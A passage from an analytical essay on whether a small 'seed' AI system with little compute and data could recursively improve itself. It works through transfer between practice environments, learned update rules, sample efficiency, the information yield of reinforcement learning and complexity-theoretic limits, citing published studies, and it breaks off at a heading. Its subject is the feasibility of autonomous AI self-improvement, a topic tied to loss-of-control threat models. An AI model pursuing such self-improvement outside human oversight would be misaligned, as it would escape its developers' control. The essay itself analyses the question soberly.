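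Better judgement about which ideas to test is another way to save compute. Suppose one idea in 20 works and each test takes a day. A researcher who picks ideas at random finds an improvement every 20 days on average. A researcher whose picks work one time in five finds one every five days on the same chips. With perfect judgement, each improvement would still take a day to test, so in this example better judgement can speed up research at most 20-fold.

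Leading models may already have some research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in an Anthropic comparison in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Mythos Preview was among the world's most capable models at the time. A weak seed would probably waste more runs than a human researcher, and it would have fewer runs available.

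Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than it needed further models, and proposed three:

1. Measure how much past progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms.
2. Give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how much each group discovers.
3. Test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

Researchers have since done small versions of the first and third. At small scale, better data seems to have contributed more than better model designs since 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments directly address the third question. The second would be the most useful for judging a seed, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to try it. They admit it would be expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers. A cheaper option is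 to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### The same budget buys a stronger seed each year

Even if a seed can't make up for its shortage of compute, someone who starts one later will get more for the same money. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, so $100 would have paid for 250,000 answers instead of about 330.

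*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the level. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies. After allowing for both, the paper puts the gain from better algorithms at about 3-fold a year.

The trend also mainly concerns the cost of running models, not training them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the improvement in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so a distilled model counts as outside help.

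The models available to anyone willing to start from an open model are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models on several measures. Suppose that running a model just capable enough to improve itself costs $1 million today. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, running it would cost about $77,000 next year, $5,900 the year after and $455 the year after that. The same budget would then buy a more capable starting model, but training a better successor would still take additional compute.

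## Does skill gained in one environment carry over to others?

A small seed system can practise only on tasks where each attempt takes little compute and a program can score the result, such as games, maths problems and short coding exercises. Beukman and colleagues note that modest hardware can now run simulated agents for billions or trillions of steps. But to improve itself, the seed has to get better at AI research, where one trial can take days and the result is often unclear.

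Suppose a chip can run either 100,000 games or ten small training runs in a day. If the seed learned a thousandth as much about research from each game as from a training run, and the lessons simply added up, it would learn ten times as much from a day of games as from a day of training runs. If it learned nothing about research from games, the day would be wasted. The value of practice that takes little compute therefore depends on how much of what the seed learns carries over to research.

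### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, and others had already trained on English text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a model would need, starting from scratch, to match a pretrained model of the same size. They call this the effective data transferred, *D*ₜ, and when Python was scarce it followed a simple formula:

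*D*ₜ = *k* × *D*ₚ^α × *N*^β

*D*ₚ is the number of characters of Python the pretrained model trained on, and *N* is its number of weights. For English to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *D*ₜ of about 142 million characters, so pretraining on English was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had. The formula is only a rough fit, since the researchers' own graph shows about 1,000 times for this case.

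The formula's multiple drops from 475 to about 72 with ten times as much Python, or to about 200 with a model a tenth of the size. Pretraining therefore helps most when data is scarce, which suits a modest seed, but it helps small models less than large ones.

Pretraining on data closer to Python helped more. When half the data was code in other programming languages, the multiple in the same example rose from 475 to about 1,800. Hernandez and colleagues still thought the benefit modest, and concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on other languages.

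Pretraining can also do harm. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with only a million weights did better when trained from scratch. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to lose their ability to adapt. They did little to look for a fix, and large models may behave differently. But somebody else's pretraining might hold back a seed with a very small model once it has plenty of its own experience.

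A later formula allows for a limit on what pretraining can do. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a model with 2.8 billion weights and fitted:

Loss = (*a* × *p*^(−α) + *G*) × *f*^(−β) + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of data from the new task, *E* is the irreducible loss, and *G* is the transfer gap, the part that remains no matter how much pretraining the model gets. The constants differ from those in the first formula.

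Suppose the pretraining term, *a* × *p*^(−α), is currently 1. If *G* is 0.05, unlimited pretraining could remove about 95% of the reducible loss. If *G* is 0.5, it could remove only two-thirds, and the seed would need data from the task itself to go further. A seed that practised on games could face a similar limit in research. But both formulas describe how well a model predicts text, and Hernandez and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

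### How many environments are enough?

Much of the evidence on transfer in reinforcement learning comes from games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games that generate new levels automatically, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on levels they had never seen. Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

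In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. In most games they got good at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A seed that always tested itself on the same problems could likewise appear to improve without gaining general skill.

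Training on this kind of variety doesn't take much compute. Training an agent on one game took about 24 hours on one graphics chip, or about 3 hours on the easy setting. But network size mattered, and the smallest network Cobbe and colleagues tried learned almost nothing.

DeepMind tested transfer in XLand, a simulated 3D world where the goals change as well as the terrain, which makes it a harder test than a new level of a familiar game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation. After about 700,000 different games, the final agent earned at least some reward on every new task that a person could have solved, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

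Scoring some reward is a low bar, since a task counted if the agent met its goal for even a moment. On a separate set of hand-designed tasks, the agent achieved at least 65% of the best possible total.

The system had a huge number of tasks, but it also had to keep choosing ones of suitable difficulty for each agent. Without that step, performance fell by about 65%. A seed would need a similar way to choose its own exercises, because most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach it anything.

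General practice also reduced the training needed to learn new tasks. The agent could greatly improve its score on a new task after about half an hour of further training on eight of Google's AI chips, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. A seed that could download such an agent would save a lot of compute, though it would rely on outside help.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned better with a larger network and with more tasks to practise on. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool produced higher scores on new tasks, and the larger network gained more from it. A seed with a small network might therefore benefit less from the same variety.

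All of XLand's tasks share the same controls, physics and kinds of object, so an agent can reuse much of what it learns. A coding workspace has none of these, and no number of XLand games would teach an agent to read code. The theoretical paper *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving an upper limit on how much worse an agent can do in new environments than in familiar ones. Part of that limit shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but another part depends on how different the new environments are. Adding tasks may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the target environment.

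### A learning rule learned from games

An agent that has mastered Breakout knows little about chess, but a better way of learning might be useful in both. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the update rule, which determines how an agent's weights change in response to experience. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms", describe a system that learned the rule instead:

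1. Many agents practise at once, each in its own environment. As well as choosing actions, each agent makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. A second neural network, the meta-network, uses the agents' rewards and predictions to decide how their weights should change. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is useless.
3. The system measures how well the agents perform after learning. It then calculates how to adjust the meta-network so that agents using it would learn better, and makes the adjustment.
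4. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The first rule, Disco57, came from practice on 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it, unchanged, to train agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a collection of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. For a second rule, Disco103, they added those two collections to the practice set, bringing it to 103 environments. They tested both rules on three games absent from both practice sets: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

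Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or competed with the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. The rules also worked in environments where the agents saw and did very different things from those in the practice set, and for agents with more weights and data than the practice agents. The extra predictions were also useful. Some forecast large rewards, and others forecast how uncertain the agent would be about its later choices.

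The rule improved as the practice environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as the agents got more experience overall. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its rule came entirely from toy environments, most of them so simple that a table could list every situation. Agents that used the rule beat human players at 14 Atari games, although it still performed worse than good human-designed rules. The type of environment mattered as well as the number. Adding simple chains of decisions, in which the reward comes long after the choice that earned it, made the rule work significantly better on Atari.

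This is some of the best evidence that part of an improver can get better by practicing in environments that take little compute to run, and stay better in other environments. But people designed the process that improved the rule, and the rule didn't then design a better process, so the self-improvement wasn't recursive. Finding Disco103 also took a lot of compute. It used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core.

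### The same idea on a small budget

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used practice on a scale closer to what a modest seed could run. The practice took about 616 chip-hours, or a little over three days on eight workstation graphics cards. It used 225 million steps of experience. Disco57 used about 34 billion, but its agents learned from images, which requires more experience.

In each practice game, a neural network with random weights determined how the game changed after every action, and two more random networks set the rewards. Gaspard discarded games in which a standard learning algorithm couldn't beat simple strategies, such as repeating one action, and chose 16 of the rest.

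The trained rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 games in the study. On four new games from the same generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015. The six human-designed games were harder. The table shows average scores after 4 million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
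| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

On these games, Gaspard's rule closed 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, averaging about 43%. So the rule carried over, but it lost more than half of its advantage. It was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents did almost as well as DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far worse than agents using the untrained rule.

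Gaspard ran the process only once and can't tell whether the rule needed more varied games, more practice or both. Still, a small seed would have the resources to practise this way, and the result shows that a system can learn something useful about learning even from random games, though it would have got better results by downloading the existing algorithm DQN.

Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games, even though its practice set had included Atari. This is possibly because Gaspard gave it small networks, a readout of the console's memory and 4 million steps, while its practice agents had learned from images over 20 million to 200 million steps. A rule that works well in a data centre may therefore be much less useful on a seed's hardware.

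Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, moved Disco103 from single-player games to team tasks. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07 points during training. To find out which agent had improved, they paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner. This pair scored 0.12 points lower than the team had before training, so the agent had become slightly worse without its trained partner.

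In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, agents trained with a standard team method scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because they had settled into rigid routines and got in each other's way. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. A seed that practises with copies of itself could easily develop routines that work only with those copies, so it would need to test its gains with other partners or on other tasks.

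### From maths and code to other work

For a seed built on a language model, the most useful transfer would be from maths and code to AI research. Both subjects have verifiable rewards, and AI research uses them.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from maths, code and logic problems, which simple programs could score. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers kept those rewards but added general tasks, scored by another model. They evidently didn't want to rely on skill carrying over from maths and code alone. This is weak evidence against transfer, because adding general tasks could be worthwhile even if a lot had already carried over.

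There are reasons to expect some transfer. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning strengthened habits, such as checking work, that would be useful in almost any long task. The hyperagents described earlier also kept some of their skill at improving programs when given a new task.

But a maths problem comes with a question and a right answer. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and often has to judge a result before anyone knows whether it will hold up. Practice on maths and code gives a model little chance to learn either. Also, the hyperagents were already practising how to improve programs, which is closer to research than maths is.

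The leading laboratories' models have become better at maths, code and research judgement, but developers train them on many things at once, so their progress doesn't show whether skill gained in one environment carries over to others. If a new model chooses better experiments, the improvement could come from maths practice, from direct training on research tasks or from better pretraining.

A cleaner test would train several copies of one model with the same compute, one only on maths, one only on code and one on a mixture. Researchers would then compare them on unfamiliar research tasks, such as predicting which of two training methods will work better. They would also need a copy that practised research directly, to measure how much the seed system loses by choosing practice that needs fewer resources.

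### When only narrow ability speeds up

Cunningham and colleagues model what happens if practice improves some abilities much more than others. They distinguish narrow ability, which helps an AI find better algorithms, from broad ability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. In the model, only narrow ability feeds back into the self-improvement loop, so an AI could get better at AI research faster and faster without a similar acceleration elsewhere.

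Whether broad ability speeds up too depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency reaches it, and on how that share changes. For broad ability to accelerate, the following total has to be above 1:

Feedback strength of the narrow loop + change in pass-through

Pass-through is the percentage rise in broad ability from a 1% rise in efficiency. The second term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in pass-through from a 1% rise in efficiency.

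Suppose the narrow loop has a feedback strength of 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Pass-through starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The total is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad ability slows even while efficiency speeds up. If this pattern continued, broad ability would never rise more than about 5.3-fold, however efficient the algorithms became.

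Pass-through could fall if broad tasks need something that narrow ones don't. An AI can improve a piece of code by running it thousands of times, but it can't learn to manage a company that way, because the data takes years to collect. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, including software, games and mathematics. Progress could remain slow in fields where results are harder to check.

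Their best guess, however, is that pass-through has been roughly constant so far, because each tenfold increase in compute has kept adding about the same amount to the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is only partly reassuring, because AI tests mostly have answers that are easy to check and could miss a slowdown in the abilities that are hardest to practise.

A narrow system could also discover something that makes it broad. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating its weights while in use. An AI might find such an algorithm while trying only to score well on a research benchmark, then use it to learn subjects it had never practised.

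### Stalling on the other half of the job

Uneven progress can also cause the growth spurts mentioned earlier, in which the narrow loop speeds up and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

They consider a process with two necessary parts whose compute costs add together. In terms of efficiency:

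1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

*A* is the overall efficiency, *A*₁ is the efficiency of the part AI can't improve, and *A*₂ is the efficiency of the part it can. Making *A*₂ enormous nearly eliminates the resources needed for the part AI can improve, but the other part still needs as much as before.

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on the part AI can improve and 10 on the other. Improvements to the AI's part make further improvements easier to find, with a direct elasticity of 0.4. A 1% rise in overall efficiency also makes the AI capable enough to find 1% more improvements. If *s* is the AI's part as a share of the remaining hours, overall efficiency accelerates as long as this total is above 1:

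0.4 + *s* − (1 − *s*)

The first two terms represent the feedback within the AI's part. The last term is there because each further improvement matters less overall as that part shrinks.

| Improvement in the AI's part | Hours for the whole run | Overall gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 1.20 |
| 2-fold | 55 | 1.8-fold | 1.04 |
| 3-fold | 40 | 2.5-fold | 0.90 |
| 10-fold | 19 | 5.3-fold | 0.35 |
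| 100-fold | 10.9 | 9.2-fold | −0.43 |

The acceleration ends when the run has become twice as efficient, and the overall gain always stays below tenfold. This is Thorstad's bottleneck with added feedback that makes the early gains come faster without raising the limit.

Another spurt of improvement can follow if the AI learns to improve the other part. If the seed has practised only one kind of work, this depends on whether its skill transfers to the second kind. Without transfer, it would have to practise the second kind directly, and it would probably have done so already if that took few resources.

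We can better judge how long a spurt will last if we know what share of the remaining time goes to work the system can improve.

### How much transfer would a modest seed need?

We can put transfer into the feedback equation as a separate link. Suppose a seed practises on coding exercises and wants to get better at research:

Feedback strength = direct effect + (efficiency → coding) × (coding → research) × (research → new improvements)

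The middle link is transfer, the percentage rise in research ability that comes with a 1% rise in coding ability. Take a direct effect of 0.4, a first link of 0.5 and a last link of 1.4, as in the earlier example where progress accelerated:

| Transfer | Feedback strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 0.86 | 1.0 | Growth stays exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Progress slows |
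| 0 | 0.4 | Progress slows much more |

With these numbers, the seed needs at least 0.86% more research ability from each 1% gain in coding. Stronger links elsewhere would lower that requirement. For example, doubling the last link to 2.8 would cut it to 0.43%. If the last link were only 0.8, even perfect transfer would leave the feedback strength at 0.8.

Nobody has measured this number for AI research. In Gaspard's experiment, a learning rule lost more than half of its advantage when it moved from generated games to human-designed ones. The two scales aren't the same, but research is much further from coding exercises than Lunar Lander is from another small game. A transfer of 0.86 therefore looks hard to reach for a seed that practises only on tasks that need little compute.

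Transfer also has to continue as the seed keeps practicing. Early coding practice might teach it to plan and test its work, which would help with research, but later practice might mostly teach it tricks for the exercises. Its coding scores would then keep rising while its research stopped improving. The seed would have to test its research ability separately and look for new exercises when this happened.

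Much less transfer is needed if self-sustaining acceleration isn't the goal. With a transfer of 0.5, the seed in the table would still improve, but more and more slowly. Its total improvement could still be large if it started with a capable pretrained model and had several years.

A seed could also make transfer easier by practising on small AI experiments. With five-minute trials like those in Karpathy's autoresearch, one chip could run up to 288 a day. The chip could run far more games than that, but each trial is real AI research. What the seed learned would then only have to carry over from small models to larger ones, as many of the improvements tested by researchers do.

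To keep improving itself, the seed only needs its skills to transfer to whatever part of AI research is holding it back at the time. It could be bad at medicine or law and still build a better successor. To become highly capable outside AI research, either its skills would have to transfer to those fields or it would need a way to learn them from the little experience it could get.

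## How much outside experience does a small system need?

By the age of 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Recent open language models have trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is at least 100,000 times as many words. The gap is similar in games. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years' worth of human games, then played against itself for about 13,300 years of game time. Twelve training setups split that practice, so each had more than 1,100 years.

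These comparisons appear in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on why machines seem to learn so much more slowly than people. The answer matters a lot for a seed with little outside data, because if it could learn as efficiently as a child, the text it needed would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Is a better algorithm missing?

One explanation is that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Byrnes believes the brain is far more sample-efficient than existing neural networks, though he bases his estimate that one gaming card would be enough mainly on how much computing the brain does. The essay argues that most of the gap comes from prior learning, model size and unfair comparisons.

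There is good evidence that prior learning matters. In a 2018 experiment described in the essay, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game. People finished in under two minutes with the normal graphics, but took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random when the main clues about objects were hidden. A learning program that played a smaller version was mostly unaffected by the disguises, because it started with no information about what ladders or keys are for.

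Children also learn from more than words. The essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain. Byrnes objects that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as anyone else, although by his estimate vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. This seems a strong objection, because if losing nearly all the data makes so little difference, the amount of data can't explain much.

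Model size is another part of the essay's explanation. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, and a rumoured figure for Claude Mythos, one of the largest models, is 10 trillion weights. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula:

Loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the size term and the data term each add 0.2 to the loss, and β is 0.3. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could double to 0.4 without raising the total. The model would then need about a tenth of the data, which is a large reduction but far smaller than a factor of 100,000.

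Even this may be too generous. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula fits poorly when text is scarce and models train on it repeatedly. In the paper's experiments, a shortage of data hurt large models more than small ones, but the formula predicts the same penalty for both.

Byrnes also argues that the gap remains under a fair comparison. Suppose an AI spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then practiced driving for 30 hours. He says no known general learning algorithm would make it a competent driver, or somebody would have built self-driving cars that way. The essayist replied that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program would have perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The program would need more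 than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Nobody has tried this, so for now the brain can do something that no known algorithm can.

### Learning a new game

Tests on unfamiliar games give more direct evidence about prior learning. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models on small grid games whose rules the players had to work out. Coloured squares replaced recognisable objects. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the models could learn only from the record of play in their input.

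The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Two reinforcement-learning programs that started from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. So neural networks can look very inefficient without prior training and nearly as efficient as people with it, which supports the essay.

But prior training didn't help every model equally. By the paper's main count, the best model solved 65% of the levels and the smallest, with 9 billion weights, solved 11%. People solved 75%. Besides their training, the models had general hints about games of this type. After winning a level, some models repeated the same route even when they had already described a shorter one.

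A much smaller model can learn quickly if its prior training is close to the new task. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 35 million weights on recordings of people playing about 17 games. The model then predicted the result of each move in games that weren't in its training data. After each move, it compared its prediction with the actual result and updated its weights 20 times.

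The researchers counted how often each rule came into play before the model could predict its effects reasonably well. For half of the 69 rules, 36 occurrences or fewer were enough. The model learned few of the rules when its weights were frozen. A general-purpose language model that read the whole game as text learned fewer than half as many rules as the small model.

This is encouraging for a seed with little compute, but the task was easier than playing the games. People had chosen the moves, so the model didn't have to explore or discover the goal. The games also had no randomness and showed nearly everything on the screen.

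The games came from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test that counts how many actions an AI needs to finish a new game and sets its human baseline from people's first attempts. In *Tycho* (2026), agents built on leading models infer a game's rules and write them as a program, and they reach the full efficiency score on many of the 25 public games. These agents need very little experience of the new game, but their models were already trained on an enormous amount of other data.

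### Buying experience with compute

If most human efficiency comes from prior learning and a large brain, a seed can't match that efficiency just by finding a clever algorithm. It also has to do the earlier learning, run a larger model or process each example more, all of which take compute. The essay concludes that training a human-level system would probably take at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer graphics card. A finished model might fit on one card, but according to the essay, it probably couldn't improve itself dramatically on that card.

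The best-developed way to use compute in place of experience is to learn a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The system can then practise inside those predictions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead. After two hours of play, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.16 times the human score. DQN had reached 0.96 with 500 times as much play.

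A later version beat people on 15 of the 26 games but failed badly on others. In Private Eye, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. Most of its failures came in games where rewards are rare and a player has to explore systematically or plan far ahead, whereas people start with some idea of what is worth trying.

The compute needed depends heavily on the method. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that learning from two hours of play on one RTX 3090 graphics card took 4 to 4.5 hours with DreamerV3 and 145 to 150 hours with DIAMOND. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single system that learned all 26 games in about 3.5 hours per game on consumer cards and averaged 110% of the human score. A modest seed system could manage this amount of compute, at least for simple games.

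The same approach works with recordings. According to the essay, Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes doesn't think imagined practice explains how people learn so quickly. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he would count them all as practice even if it had learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest. People who replay a game in their heads are paying little attention to anything else, so they can't have fitted in thousands of extra years of practice. But he agrees that imagined practice is useful when compute is plentiful and data is very scarce. A seed with little of either gets much less from it.

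More compute can also get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens, not much more than a 12-year-old has heard. Models trained on the same text too many times started to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large weights, up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

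Five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the researchers estimated that this approach could achieve at most a 5.17-fold gain.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If each of the five models read the text 16 times, as the researchers' settings suggest, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate would need about 19 days at full speed to do this, but less than six hours for one model to read the text once. A seed system could do the longer training if it had the time, but a fourfold gain would close little of the 100,000-fold gap.

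The gain was larger when the researchers trained an already pretrained model on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, slightly more than one model trained the usual way on 73 billion. Part of the improvement came from updating the weights after smaller batches of text, which raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5% with no extra data.

Xu and colleagues added a second training task, in which the model predicts text with random words hidden from its input. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, but each training step needed a second pass through the model.

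Some methods save both data and compute. The essay describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens generated by cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model whose initial training used ten times as many tokens of web text. A seed could generate this kind of data itself, so some useful preparation for learning language needs no outside data.

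### How much does one attempt teach?

Reinforcement learning lets a seed produce its own experience, but each attempt gives it very little information. Ord explains why in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token at every step, which provides about 3 bits of new information per token through most of training. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it may write thousands of tokens before receiving any feedback on whether it succeeded.

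If the chance of success is *p*, the result of one attempt provides at most:

Information in bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Here is the most a model could learn from a billion tokens:

| Type of training | Results it sees | Most information available |
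|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion tokens | About 3 billion bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 100,000 passes or fails | 100,000 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million tokens per attempt | 1,000 passes or fails | 1,000 bits |

The reinforcement-learning rows assume a 50% success rate. A weak seed that succeeded 1% of the time would get only about 80 bits from its 1,000 long attempts.

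Ord warns that these are upper limits, and a model may not use all the information it receives. Much of what pretraining teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Scoring partial success can provide more than one bit per attempt, though he isn't sure a model could use more than a few bits.

A few bits can also help a lot if a model already knows what to try. Picking the best of 1,000 familiar strategies takes only about 10 bits. This may be why reinforcement learning works so well after pretraining, when the model already has many useful habits to strengthen. A seed that had to learn language from pass-or-fail results would have no realistic chance of succeeding.

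AlphaZero could learn from scratch partly because its search gave it a move to imitate at every position, not just a result at the end of each game. A seed system could do the same wherever it can search, but searching takes compute. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing great skill at the tasks developers train on, but will improve other abilities less than pretraining did.

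### Can a closed system learn anything new?

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, wanted to define self-improvement to cover only agents that get no outside information after they start and have to work out for themselves how to improve. In an email quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he counted books on how to write books as self-improvement, but not human education or evolution.

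Mahoney uses algorithmic information theory to argue that such a system can gain very little. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program rewrites itself *n* times, anyone with the original program and the number *n* can reproduce the final version by running the original for *n* rounds. The final version's complexity can therefore exceed the original's by only about log₂ *n* bits, the space needed to write down *n*, plus a constant. Log₂ *n* is about 20 for a million rounds and 30 for a billion. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that the system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

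In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it limits ability. Adding random bits to a program raises its complexity without making it better at anything. Given enough time and memory, a very short program could also simulate a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Everything that life learned would add almost nothing to the program's complexity.

Mahoney's measure ignores how long a program takes to run. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a program can improve by finding a faster program that does the same thing. In chess, for example, the rules determine the best move in every position, but no computer could find it by checking every possible game. After millions of practice games, AlphaZero can choose a strong move in a moment. By Mahoney's measure it has learned almost nothing, even though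 it plays much better. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics imply all their theorems, but finding the proofs can take centuries.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can find in data. Calculating it means finding the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed compute budget. The description includes both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the information in the model alone, so it leaves out the noise.

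The area under the loss curve and above the final loss gives a rough estimate of how much structure a model has absorbed. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the model has absorbed about half a million bits.

Simple computations can produce a lot of such structure. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very short rules, produces patterns that move and collide in predictable ways. A learner without enough compute to calculate every cell can still learn how those patterns behave. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

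Kim and colleagues found something similar with language. They trained a model with 300 million weights, used it to generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The fresh model learned more from the same outside data, reaching a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without the generated text. Keeping the original text in the mixture was important, because models trained only on generated text can get worse.

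Computation can't reveal facts that depend on something outside the system. A closed seed could prove theorems, but it couldn't work out how an untested material behaves or what its users want. Much of AI research depends less on such outside facts. A seed with some text and a chip can run experiments to find out which training method works best on that text.

But Yudkowsky's examples assume unlimited computing power, and he admits that a mind running on a laptop might be much more limited in practice. A seed that is short of both data and compute can't easily use one to make up for the other.

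### Three conditions for learning alone

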